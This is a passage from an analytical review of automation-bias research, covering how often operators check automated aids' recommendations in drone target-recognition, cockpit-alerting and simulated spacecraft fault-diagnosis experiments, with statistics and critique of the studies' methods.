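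In some jobs, operators get the feedback anyway. If accepting a recommendation sends the drone on a closer pass, the operator soon sees the pipes. But after a strike, the wreckage may be ambiguous or nobody may go to look, so operators may learn least from the decisions with the largest *L*.

### Whether unverified acceptance is irrational

The cost rule explains some of the evidence on complacency quite well. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review, finds complacency where manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, which is where *c* is highest. In a 2012 conference paper summarised by Aerossurance, Gemma Innes-Jones proposed dropping the word "complacency" and asking instead whether the person perceived the risk and, if so, whether they chose to tolerate it. Under the rule, somebody who misjudges *p* needs better information, while somebody who knows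 *p* and accepts the risk has given too little weight to *L* or faces too high a *c*.

A case on the same page shows how poor an estimate of *p* can be. In 2015 a team of railway workers near Doncaster had a near miss while walking back along a line while trains were running. They had made the walk earlier that day without incident and assumed they could do it again, but one safe walk is very little evidence about the risk of a rare and fatal event.

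The burden of checking does not explain every failure to check. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single-task settings such as reading scans, where no second task competed for attention. A defender of the rule can reply that mental effort counts too, so *c* was never zero. But if effort can take whatever value makes the behaviour rational, the rule no longer explains anything. The case against the operator is stronger when no plausible value of *c* would justify skipping the check. The paper describes a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of the pilots using it did so despite contrary cockpit indications, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Looking at the engine indicators takes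 seconds, and shutting down the good engine could lose the aircraft.

Economists have measured the trade-off more directly by showing people how confident the software is in each case. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid online participants to classify statements as true or false with the help of an AI's probability estimates. Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is consistent with the rule, and this only slightly affected the quality of their own information. The larger problem was that they gave the AI's estimate too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident about what they had worked out themselves. When the AI was confident, participants who saw its estimate would have been more accurate if they had simply followed it.

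Agarwal and colleagues measured the harm from wrongly rejecting correct recommendations in a real fact-checking task. They found that accuracy was highest when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest. They contrast this with earlier work by Athey and colleagues and by Dell'Acqua, in which precise predictions reduced human effort so much that withholding some of the AI's information could be better. How much effort people withdraw evidently depends on the task. The fact-checking result also depends on two conditions that a targeting aid may not meet. The AI's stated probabilities have to match its real error rates, and wrongly calling a claim true has to be as bad as wrongly calling one false, which is how the experiment scored them.

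Jovchevski and colleagues treat the question as one of fault. They distinguish weak automation bias, in which a person follows the aid without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, from strong automation bias, in which the person knows of the evidence and follows the aid anyway. They associate the weak form with negligence. They consider the strong form wrong for reasons beyond the errors it causes, because deferring to a machine interferes with the operator's autonomy and with the duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high.

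Judging an operator negligent for not checking the evidence requires the cost rule, or something like it. He could learn whether the evidence contradicted the aid only by looking, so a contradiction can't settle whether he should have looked. If the aid had a long and relevant record and accepting its recommendation risked only a wasted pass, his decision was reasonable even though it turned out badly. The distinction between operators who failed to consult the evidence and those who knew what it showed also leaves out the participants in the life-support experiment who opened the evidence without taking it in.

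An operator can also reasonably trust the aid over his own eyes. Suppose the aid's recommendations are right 99 times in 100, and the operator, judging from the picture, is right 9 times in 10, with mistakes unrelated to the aid's. Among 1,000 recommendations, he will think he sees an error in 9 of the 10 wrong ones and in 99 of the 990 right ones. When he and the aid disagree, the aid is therefore right 99 times out of 108, or 92 percent of the time. He should believe it, but rejecting the target is still the better choice if accepting a wrong one is more than 11 times as bad as missing a real one. He can defer to the aid when the decision is whether to make a closer pass. Before a strike, he should refuse or find another source, while admitting that the aid is probably right.

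The duty to exercise judgement would remain even if the aid were never wrong, so a long record of success does not remove it. In practice the duty applies to high-stakes decisions, where checking is usually justified under the cost rule anyway. The duty and the rule can conflict when the aid is much better than the person at reading the picture. Leaving people out of the decision may then be justified under the rule, but Jovchevski and colleagues would count this as a loss even if it led to fewer mistakes.

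Jovchevski and colleagues excuse operators who had no real opportunity to check. They argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts took only a few seconds to approve each target proposed by Lavender, a system that generated lists of potential targets. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the analysts did not have enough time to verify a target or act on what they found, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system and not to the analysts' bias.

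## What operators did in target-recognition and drone experiments

In some drone experiments, participants heard or saw the aid's verdict on one display and had to press a button to see the photographs on another. The software could therefore record which verdicts they accepted without looking at the photographs. Eye trackers provided a similar record for alerts about an aircraft's own systems. Other experimenters recorded only correct responses and errors, so readers have to infer from those whether participants looked.

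### Opening the drone photographs

Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people, with an average age of about 23, look for threats in photographs from a swarm of drones. Each participant did 100 ten-second trials. Every trial showed four new photographs, and in some trials one contained a person, who counted as the threat. An automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial. Participants also had to use a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair. They could see only the circle or the photographs at one time, and switching between them took half a second each way. Each trial was worth up to ten points for tracking and five for detection, and a cash bonus depended on performance.

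Chung and Yang say participants "blindly followed" the detector when they reported a threat after "Danger" or did nothing after "Clear" without opening the photographs. On average, the 130 participants opened the photographs on about 57 percent of trials and blindly followed the detector on about 37 percent. On the other 6 percent or so, they presumably went against the detector without looking.

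The detector was wrong on 30 to 38 percent of trials, and participants learned after every trial whether it had been right. They still followed it without checking more than a third of the time. That figure includes trials on which the detector's output was "Clear", which is not a target recommendation, so it doesn't measure how often participants approved target recommendations without checking.

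Chung and Yang split the participants among five levels of reliability, from 62 to 70 percent. At every level, the detector caught 80 percent of threats and gave a false alarm on 40 percent of the trials without one. Only the number of threats changed. Their counts of hits, misses and false alarms show that this greatly changed how often a "Danger" alert was correct, even though overall reliability varied by only eight percentage points.

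| Overall reliability | Trials with a threat, out of 100 | "Danger" correct | "Clear" correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 percent | 10 | 18 percent | 96 percent |
| 64 percent | 20 | 33 percent | 92 percent |
| 66 percent | 30 | 46 percent | 88 percent |
| 68 percent | 40 | 57 percent | 82 percent |
| 70 percent | 50 | 67 percent | 75 percent |

At 62 percent reliability, participants had good reason to accept "Clear" without checking but very little reason to believe "Danger". At 70 percent, the two announcements were about equally trustworthy. Chung and Yang calculated a single blind-following ratio for each person across all 100 trials, combining both announcements. On average, about 48 of the 100 trials began with "Clear", and participants blindly followed the aid on only 37 of the 100. Those 37 could all have been "Clear" trials or all "Danger" trials. Neither extreme is likely, but the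 ratio can't be used to determine how many "Danger" alerts participants accepted without checking.

Participants also differed widely around these averages. They rated their trust in the detector after each trial, and Chung and Yang used these ratings to sort them into three types. The 91 "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust changed gradually with the detector's record, opened the photographs on 51 percent of trials. The 25 "disbelievers", whose trust stayed very low, opened them on 78 percent, and the 14 "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down, on 54 percent. Because the sorting did not use behaviour, the link between low trust and frequent checking is not an artefact of how the groups were defined.

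Even within the largest type, the standard deviation of the checking rate was 35 percentage points, compared with the 29 expected if every rate from 0 to 100 percent had been equally common. Many of these 91 people must therefore have checked nearly always or hardly ever, so the average of 51 percent describes few of them. Some of the spread may come from pooling the five reliability levels, because people who heard mostly false alarms had different reasons to check from people who didn't.

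The disbelievers checked on 27 more trials per 100 than the Bayesian decision makers. They scored about 14 more detection points, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and about 133 fewer tracking points. That is roughly half a detection point gained and five tracking points lost for each extra check. The disbelievers may simply have been worse at tracking, since nobody assigned them at random to check more. The scoring also took half a point off a correct threat report for each second of delay, so the detection points understate how much careful checking improved accuracy. But a gap this wide suggests that the disbelievers checked more than the task rewarded. A heavier penalty for wrong reports could easily have reversed that.

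Even in this simple task, detection scores are a poor substitute for the log of button presses. All three types averaged between 375 and 402 of the 500 detection points, and somebody who followed the detector every time could earn at most 350. The higher averages don't prove that checking caught errors, because a participant in the 62 percent group who never looked and never reported anything would have been right on 90 trials out of 100 and earned 450 points.

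Knowing in advance which operators will check an aid's recommendations would be useful. Chung and Yang tried to predict a person's trust type from seven scores for personality, mood and attitudes, such as neuroticism and expectations of automation. Their model was right 70 percent of the time, but 91 of the 130 participants belonged to one type, so guessing that type for everybody would be right about as often. Unlike that guess, the model did identify some people of the rarer types, but it is not ready to be used for choosing operators.

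Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, ran a very similar task with 60 university students. Their detector stayed silent when it found no threat, and their software recorded the time of every switch between displays. They told each participant either the detector's overall chance of being right, its predictive values, or its hit rate and correct rejection rate (the share of threats it catches and the share of harmless scenes it leaves unmarked). Participants given the overall figure or the predictive values relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than those given the hit and correct rejection rates. A participant also has to know how common threats are to use those rates.

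Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with an airport officer whose alarm is right only 16 percent of the time. They conclude that, if missing a threat has no especially serious consequences, he needs to search only 16 of every 100 bags that set it off. This can't work as a rule for checking, because he can't tell which 16 contain threats until he opens the bags. If one of the 100 is worth searching, all of them are. An operator can use a predictive value to decide whether alerts of a certain kind deserve checking, but not to identify which of them are wrong.

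A "likelihood alarm", which gives graded warnings, provides the operator with more information than a plain alarm. Robohub's *building better trust between humans and machines* describes a version of the task in which participants play a soldier watching photographs from four drones, aided by one of these two alarms. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, found that trust stabilizes as a person keeps using an aid, and that a more transparent aid may reduce the cry-wolf effect. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) also studied trust, using two displays and four drones with detectors that were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. Participants rated their trust after each trial.

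Trust ratings are only a rough guide to how often operators check an aid's recommendations. In Chung and Yang's experiment, people with very low trust checked more, but the ratings were little help in predicting how often anyone else did. The oscillators, whose ratings were erratic, opened the photographs almost exactly as often as people whose trust was steady.

### Where drone pilots looked

An eye tracker can show what an operator does between alerts as well as after them. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) recorded the gaze of 39 student pilots as each flew one simulated drone through nine mission legs. The pilots flew to target locations and reported what the camera showed there. On the way, they searched the surveillance image for small, camouflaged targets and watched gauges for faults in the drone.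 In three of the four groups, a sound alerted the pilots to faults, but no group had an aid for finding targets.

Unusually for target recognition, pilots in this experiment check an alert by looking at gauges, which show the raw evidence behind it, while their work with the surveillance image competes with checking. One group had perfect alerts. Two groups had alerts that were 60 percent reliable, with mostly false alarms in one group and mostly misses in the other, and the experimenters told these pilots which kind of error to expect. The fourth group had no alerts.

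| | No alerts | Perfect alerts | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges, when not busy | 13.0 percent | 5.7 percent | 11.3 percent | 18.6 percent |
| Share of gaze on the surveillance image, when not busy | 50.0 percent | 58.7 percent | 56.4 percent | 45.5 percent |
| Time to first look at the gauges, when busy | 19 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 16 seconds | 4.0 seconds |
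| Faults detected, when busy | 92 percent | 100 percent | 42 percent | 58 percent |

Pilots with perfect alerts looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots without alerts, which was sensible, since they could wait for an alert before looking. When alerts were prone to false alarms, busy pilots took 16 seconds to look at the gauges after an alert, while pilots without alerts took 19 seconds to look after a fault began. Frequent false alarms had therefore made alerts lose most of their effect on where pilots looked. Pilots whose alerts tended to miss faults looked as promptly as those with perfect alerts, presumably because an alert that rarely sounds without cause is worth checking.

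The delay mattered only when pilots were busy inspecting imagery. At quieter times, every group detected every fault, and pilots with false-alarm-prone alerts responded in about three seconds. These pilots responded readily when checking took little effort, so they hadn't concluded that the alerts were worthless.

Pilots with miss-prone alerts watched the gauges more than pilots who had no alerts, but when busy they detected only 58 percent of faults, compared with 92 percent for the unaided group. Looking longer at the surveillance image didn't obviously help either. Pilots with perfect alerts gave it 58.7 percent of their gaze and found 82 percent of the camouflaged targets when not busy, while unaided pilots gave it 50 percent and found 89 percent. The differences between groups in target detection were only marginally significant, so these results don't show that looking more does harm,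 only that people can look more without finding more.

Each group had about ten pilots, so the smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. The gaze shares for the four areas of the screen also add up to between 104 and 111 percent, depending on the group, when they should total no more than 100. The contrast between 4 and 16 seconds is large enough to hold despite these problems, and the overall differences in time to first look were highly significant.

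Wickens and colleagues also inferred, on weaker evidence, that pilots spent an extra 7.5 seconds examining the gauges to make sure that the alert was true. They based this on the difference between how much false alarms delayed the first look and how much they delayed the response. This would be a rare direct estimate of how long a person spends on verification. But the unaided group's average response to a fault came after 11.5 seconds and its average first look after 19, and nobody can recognise a fault on a gauge before looking at it. The two averages must cover different sets of events, perhaps because one includes faults that pilots never reported, so subtracting one from the other is unreliable.

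### Why false alarms and misses affect attention differently

An alert gives the operator a reason to look at one thing at one moment, but the reason weakens as the share of false alerts rises. If most alerts are false, the operator will probably finish the current task before looking, or not look at all. When the aid is silent, the operator has no particular object to check, but has more reason to search the raw imagery the more targets the aid misses. Guarding against misses requires searching steadily, which constantly competes with other work. False alarms should therefore mainly lower compliance with alerts, and misses should lower reliance on the aid's silence.

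In target identification, the need to check can depend heavily on the aid's response. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) in which an aid helped participants tell friendly soldiers from enemies. A "friendly" response was always right, so checking it was a waste of time. After an "unknown" response, the soldier could be friendly, hostile or neutral, and participants had to find out by other means. An overall checking rate for such an aid would be almost meaningless because it would combine these two cases.

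If the two effects were separate, operators whose aid never missed anything could ignore the raw evidence until an alert came, however many false alarms the aid gave. The gaze data cast doubt on this. Pilots with false-alarm-prone alerts directed 11.3 percent of their gaze at the gauges, about twice the share for pilots with perfect alerts, even though the aid announced nearly every fault.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, designed a stronger test. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In each of 80 half-minute trials, they had to judge whether the gauge showed a fault, meaning a reading outside a permitted range that changed from trial to trial. For one group, the aid announced all 40 faults but also gave 32 false alarms. For another, it gave no false alarms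 but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The experimenters told the students beforehand which kind of error to expect.

The important measure was tracking error in the seconds before any fault or alert. Students whose aid gave false alarms but never missed a fault had no need to watch the gauge then and could have put all their attention into tracking. They still tracked significantly worse than students with a perfect aid. Their tracking error (243) was also somewhat higher than that of students with the miss-prone aid (182), although that difference could have been chance. False alarms evidently reduced reliance as well as compliance.

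False alarms may have made the students distrust the alarm system in general, so that they also stopped trusting it when it was silent. Or the students may have looked at the gauge early to prepare for checking the next alarm. Reading the gauge took mental arithmetic and nearly half the alarms were false, so a student who had already worked out the permitted range could judge the next alarm much faster. Tracking error can't distinguish between these explanations, because it shows that attention had gone elsewhere but not why.

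More false alarms don't always worsen overall performance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe studied pilots who had to track a target while watching a traffic display for aircraft on a collision course. When a lower alert threshold produced four false alarms for every miss, pilots complied less but performed better on both tasks than when the two errors were equally common. A lower threshold frees attention by letting people leave the raw display alone between alerts, but it also interrupts them more often. Which effect is larger may depend on how many of the alerts are false and how hard they are to check. In the lower-threshold condition, about 28 percent of the basic two-level alerts were false, compared with 44 percent in the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

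*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) continues the research on drones by examining how an aid's tendency towards one kind of error affects trust in it and dependence on it in a simulated collision-avoidance task.

A threshold that favours false alarms gives operators more false target nominations to catch, but those false nominations also make them slower to check when they are busy.

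### Checking inferred from errors

When an experiment doesn't record whether people looked, the best evidence is how they respond to the aid's mistakes. An operator who doesn't look accepts true and false alerts alike, so the share of alerts people accept without looking can't be higher than the share of false alerts they accept. In the gauge experiment, students whose aid was prone to false alarms agreed with 93 percent of its true alerts and 35 percent of its false ones, so they accepted at most about 35 percent of alerts without reading the gauge. The real figure may be much lower, since the gauge was hard to read and some students will have misread it.

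This reasoning assumes that students didn't use any cue that distinguished true alerts from false ones when choosing which to check. That assumption is fair when every alert is the same recorded word, but less safe for target recognition, where a thumbnail or location can make some nominations look more doubtful than others before the operator opens any of them.

Operators' errors can also show that they search without being prompted. Students with the miss-prone aid detected about 95 percent of the faults it missed, which they could do only by reading the gauge while the aid was silent. They also mistakenly reported faults on 18 percent of the trials where there was no fault and the aid was silent.

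*Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) provides similar evidence from a task with real target cues. The 18 participants were stationed at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, and a third of them had some experience with drones. They watched one, two or four simulated drone videos at a time, each five minutes long. In each video, the drone flew over 250 parked vehicles, and the targets were the ten sport-utility vehicles with open tailgates. For some participants, an aid drew the corners of a square around nine of the targets and two other vehicles. For others, it marked six targets and five other vehicles. A third group had no aid.

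The three groups did almost equally well. Participants found 95.2 percent of the targets with no aid, 94.6 percent with the poorer aid, and 94.4 percent with the better aid, and false alarms were rare in every group. Participants with the poorer aid clearly examined the video and did not just follow the squares. Someone who clicked on every marked vehicle and no others would have found 60 percent of the targets and clicked on five wrong vehicles in every video. To reach 94.6 percent, participants must have found at least 86 percent of the unmarked targets, and to keep their false alarms so low, they must have rejected most of the wrong marks.

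But the task gave them little opportunity to do anything else. The aid marked the video itself, and participants had to click on the vehicle there, so they could not accept a mark from another screen. The open tailgate was also easy to see, so even unaided participants missed so few. Carretta and colleagues suggest that the cues made no difference partly for this reason and partly because participants had to scan all the videos anyway. Each level of aid had only six participants, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

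Target cues can make operators more confident without making them more accurate. Carretta and colleagues cite two studies from the 1990s that found this, one with infrared images and the other with radar images. The added confidence may make operators less inclined to look for a second source, though neither result shows whether this happened.

Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, made target detection much harder. Their aid searched for military targets in parallel with the operator of a simulated drone, and it improved performance even when it was only 60 percent reliable. They also varied which task participants were to prioritize. When the aid was prone to false alarms, directing participants' attention to it worsened the combined performance of person and aid.

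This result is a reason for caution about the obvious remedy for careless checking, which is to tell people to pay more attention to the aided task. It has at least two explanations. Participants who concentrated on the aid may have accepted more of its false alarms, or they may have examined each alarm carefully and had less time to search for targets it hadn't marked. These explanations would lead to opposite advice, and a performance score is compatible with both. A record of which images people examined, and for how long, would help to tell them apart.

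People also keep agreeing with aids that they would do better to ignore. Wickens and Colcombe, citing Maltz and Shinar (2003) among others, say this can begin at about 75 percent reliability. The finding doesn't show that people agree without looking at the image, because someone who examines a difficult image, can't decide and then goes along with a poor aid has also relied on it too much. Making that person open the image won't correct the mistake, which was in how they weighed the aid against what they saw.

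### Scripted aids and real recognition software

Du and colleagues observe that few studies of this kind used an actual recognition algorithm. They cite as an exception a neural network that McGuirl and Sarter used in 2006. In most studies, the experimenter decides beforehand how many hits, misses and false alarms the aid will produce. Chung and Yang put these in random order and paired them with randomly chosen photographs, so the four photographs shown with a false "Danger" had nothing to do with the error.

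A real recogniser often makes mistakes because something in the picture resembles a target, such as pipes that look like a launcher, and the same resemblance can mislead the operator. In the drone tasks run by Du and colleagues, any person in a photograph was a threat, so participants didn't have to tell friend from enemy, and there were no lookalikes. Anyone who opened and searched all four photographs could tell whether there was a threat. In terms of the cost rule, the chance that a check would expose an error was close to 1. It would be lower for an operator facing decoys or blurred images.

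This probably makes checking look more effective in the experiments than it is in practice. The effect on how often people check is harder to guess. Operators with ambiguous images might open fewer of them, because a slow check that ends in doubt is less attractive than a quick, decisive one. But they might open more if they know the software is easily fooled.

Other features of the drone task made checking unusually worthwhile. Threats appeared in 10 to 50 percent of Chung and Yang's trials, whereas a surveillance drone can pass over hundreds of vehicles without encountering a target. The session lasted about half an hour, with a five-minute break in the middle. The detector was wrong about one time in three, and participants learned within seconds whether it had been right.

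## How checking changes with experience of a reliable aid

If an aid is more accurate than the detector in the largest drone experiment, its operators may see it succeed for hours before it fails. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin studied this situation with its simulated spacecraft life-support system. In most experiments, the aid diagnosed several faults correctly in a row and then gave a wrong diagnosis near the end. The click logs record what participants opened both while the aid was right and when it failed.

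### The life-support task

The simulation controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity in a space capsule. It runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. A repair takes a minute once the participant has ordered it. The master alarm then turns from red to green if the order was right. Otherwise it stays red, and the participant has to keep controlling the faulty system by hand and try again. Participants who accept a wrong diagnosis therefore find out within about a minute.

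The participants were engineering students and spent about four hours learning the system before they worked with the aid. They practised diagnosing faults on their own and learned which readings distinguish one fault from another. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail, so differences between groups within an experiment can't be due to some people not knowing this.

An early experiment with 24 participants tested whether a warning is enough to make people check an aid thoroughly. Some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen errors checked more thoroughly in the later test, although some of them still checked too little. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21 percent of participants (about five people) accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it fully. Checking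 also decreased over time, a finding that the researchers' later work only partly confirmed.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

The aid has two functions, announcing faults and diagnosing them, and either can fail. Bahner and colleagues examined whether an operator who has seen one function fail becomes more careful about both. About half of their 23 participants trained with an aid that missed two faults out of ten, and the rest trained with one that missed none. To make sure the first group noticed the misses, the experimenters had them write down every fault they saw and then told them how well they had done.

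The 100-minute test included 14 faults. The aid announced and correctly diagnosed 11 of them, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

Training that included missed alarms made people watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, opening about 19 readings a minute compared with 14 in the other group. When the aid missed its first fault in the test, 18 percent of the group trained with missed alarms overlooked it until a reading had gone far out of range, compared with 80 percent of the other group. At the second missed fault, the figures were 18 and 22 percent. The other group had apparently learned from a single missed alarm during the test what the first group had learned in training.

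It did not teach either group to check diagnoses. Both opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and 74 percent of all participants accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. By then the aid had missed two of the previous four faults, so everyone had recent evidence that it could fail. Bahner and her co-authors note that their research group had earlier found the reverse pattern, in which wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more but did not make them monitor more when the aid was silent.

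Bahner and colleagues regard this as a strength in one respect, because an operator who judges each function by its own record can trust each one appropriately. But it also limits what the operator learns from a failure. An operator who has seen an aid overlook a launcher may search the raw imagery more afterwards but still accept the next label at a glance. People don't always keep their judgments separate, however. In the gauge experiment described earlier, false alarms apparently also made people watch the gauge more while the aid was silent. Announcing a fault and naming its cause are easier to tell apart than an alarm's misses and its false alarms.

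The participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had been checking less all along. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was always right, they opened an average of 49 percent of the relevant readings, while those who later caught the error opened 89 percent. Neither group's checking fell significantly over those nine faults, so the participants who erred seem to have checked less from the start, rather than cutting back because the aid had been right.

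### Eighteen correct diagnoses and one wrong one

Manzey and colleagues followed checking over a longer session in their first experiment, with 56 students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The second group's aid only diagnosed faults, and the third group's also listed what to do about them. The fourth group's aid carried out the repair steps itself once the participant agreed with the diagnosis. The session had five 40-minute blocks, with six faults in each. Everyone worked unaided in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups had their aids in the middle three. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly before misdiagnosing an extra one at the end of the fourth block.

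The aids were very useful until then. In the first block, participants' first repair order was right for 81 to 87 percent of faults, depending on the group. This rose to about 100 percent in the groups with an aid and was 91 percent in the unaided group over the same blocks.

In this experiment, participants opened fewer of the relevant readings as the aids kept being right, but the share of necessary readings they opened stayed steady, averaging 93.5 percent.

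Participants were less thorough when a check took more work. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for the simplest faults, 93.1 percent for moderately complex ones, and 91.1 percent for the hardest, which also required adjustments to the system. On the hardest faults, participants with the most automated aid completed significantly fewer steps than the other two aided groups. Most of them opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments.

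Manzey and his co-authors point out that this group never had to make adjustments after a diagnosis, because the aid did it for them, and suggest that the habit carried over into checking. The adjustments also took longer than a click, which alone may explain the result. Either way, this kind of incomplete check is easy to miss. A drone operator might likewise open the photograph every time but never ask for the second pass that would settle a doubtful case.

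When the wrong diagnosis came, 18 of the 42 aided participants accepted it. The share was 43 percent among those whose aid only diagnosed faults, 50 percent among those whose aid also listed actions, and 36 percent among those with the most automated aid, but these differences could be due to chance. Only 1 of the 14 unaided participants misdiagnosed the same fault. The high rate of checking, 93.5 percent, had therefore protected aided participants much less than one might expect. The 18 who erred had opened about as large a share of the necessary readings as the 24 who didn't.

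Lost skill can't easily explain these errors, because the aided groups still knew what the readings meant. When they had to work without the aid again in the last block, they diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had at the start, and faster. Participants with the most automated aid did get slightly worse at controlling the system by hand, while the other aided groups improved.

### The effect of one early failure

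In the second experiment, all 88 participants used the most automated aid, but their experience of it varied across four groups of 22. Two groups saw a wrong diagnosis at the very start. One of these then saw five correct diagnoses in half an hour and the other saw 20 in two hours, before the aid gave another wrong diagnosis at the end. The other two groups also saw five or 20 correct diagnoses, but the wrong one at the end was their first.

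The groups who worked for two hours rated their trust in the aid before each half-hour block and at the end. Participants who had seen no failures began with fairly high trust, which rose over the first three blocks and dropped sharply after the wrong diagnosis. In the other group, trust dropped at once and recovered slowly. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. Even so, this group's trust never reached the level of the group that had seen no failure.

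Participants who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings over the next two hours, compared with 92.0 percent among those who hadn't. If each fault needed three readings, the first group would have skipped about one reading in every 13 faults, and the second about one in every four faults. Neither rate changed significantly over the four blocks, even though the first group's trust recovered. The extra readings didn't measurably slow participants' decisions.

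A participant can trust the aid and still check it without being inconsistent. They may believe that it is nearly always right but remember that it was once wrong and the alarm stayed red. Their trust rating reflects how often they expect the aid to succeed, while their decision to check also depends on what happens if it fails.

The number of people who accepted the final wrong diagnosis in each group was as follows.

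| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, about 20 percent of participants who had not experienced an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 percent of those who had. Manzey and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but the two groups made only nine and two errors, respectively. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the test they used, gives a probability of about 5 percent that a gap this large would occur by chance. The effect is more believable because the early experiment with 24 participants similarly found that experiencing wrong diagnoses in training improved checking.

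How long the protection lasts is less certain than the summary figures suggest. Nearly all of the difference in errors comes from the half-hour sessions, where there were six errors against none. After two hours, there were three against two. But the evidence that people went on checking after an early failure comes only from the two-hour groups. Manzey and his co-authors conclude that the lasting increase in checking made errors less likely, yet in those groups it was accompanied by only one fewer error. The protection may have faded in some way that the click log didn't capture, or the split may be due to chance.

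Seeing the aid fail reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Manzey and Raja Parasuraman, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that practice alone does not overcome complacency. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means reducing errors to zero. They also suggest that the content of training matters, since being told that the aid may fail helped people less than seeing it fail.

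### What the people who erred had looked at

Of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first of these two experiments, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. In the second experiment, 5 of the 11 who erred had done so. A supervisor checking the click logs for careless operators would therefore have cleared 16 of the 29 people who erred. Software that forced operators to open every necessary reading could have helped at most the other 13.

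Some participants accepted a wrong diagnosis even after a complete check. In the first experiment, 35 people opened everything, but only 24 people in the whole experiment rejected the wrong diagnosis. At least 11 of the 35 (31 percent) therefore accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. In the second experiment, at least 5 of the 82 people who opened everything (6 percent) did the same. For the cost rule described earlier, the chance that a check reveals an error was therefore at most 69 percent in the first experiment and 94 percent in the second, even when the participant opened exactly the right sources.

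Four of the five in the second experiment could not correctly recall what they had seen. Only the fifth had clearly noticed the contradiction and overridden it, and he could not clearly explain why.

The experimenters did not question participants in the first experiment, so it is harder to tell whether the 11 who missed the error there had noticed the conflict. The best evidence is the time participants spent on each reading. Those who caught the error and those who missed it spent about the same time per reading while the aid was right, but only those who caught the error slowed down when it was wrong. Someone who saw the conflict and decided to trust the aid would probably have paused over it, so the steady pace suggests that most of the 11 did not notice it.

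Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They think the student participants were unlikely to have misread the readings to fit the diagnosis, because they were well trained and the readings unambiguously contradicted the aid. This part of their argument is weaker, because someone who misread a low flow as normal would not slow down either.

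In the missed-alarm experiment, about 80 percent of the people who erred had not opened everything they needed, and about 20 percent had opened everything. People checked much less in that experiment than in the later ones, so more of them could err by not looking. When nearly everyone opens nearly everything, as in the later experiments, failures to take in the evidence make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Requiring operators to open the imagery could have the same effect on a real console, with fewer errors overall but a larger share of them made by operators whose records show complete checking.

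### After a night without sleep

The Berlin group also tested how tiredness affects operators. Thirty-two engineering students each worked with an aid in two sessions a week apart. One session ran from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m., and the other from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., after the student had been awake for more than 20 hours. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly in each session and gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the aided part of the second session. Half of the students had the night session second, so they were very tired when the aid failed, while the other half were rested.

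Participants relied on the aid less when they were tired, even though accepting a diagnosis takes less effort than checking it. At night, they opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent during the day, and took about 23 seconds to decide instead of 20. One of the 16 participants given the wrong diagnosis at night accepted it, compared with 7 of the 16 given it during the day. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence would be much weaker if one or two people had acted differently.

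The extra care at night had drawbacks. Participants rated the night session as more effortful, and even with the aid's help they became slower at one of their side tasks as the night went on. The researchers suggest that people who know they are impaired try to compensate by being careful. They also suggest that checking may have helped participants stay awake, which would apply only when the workload is light enough to allow time for checking.

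This experiment shows that a long run of success doesn't determine how much people check. Everyone had seen the same 36 correct diagnoses over a week, yet the two halves of the sample responded very differently to the wrong one. The result doesn't show that tired operators are safe, because the students stayed up for only one night, knew they were in an experiment, and had been told to check every diagnosis. An analyst in the third month of night shifts may not be able to make the same effort.

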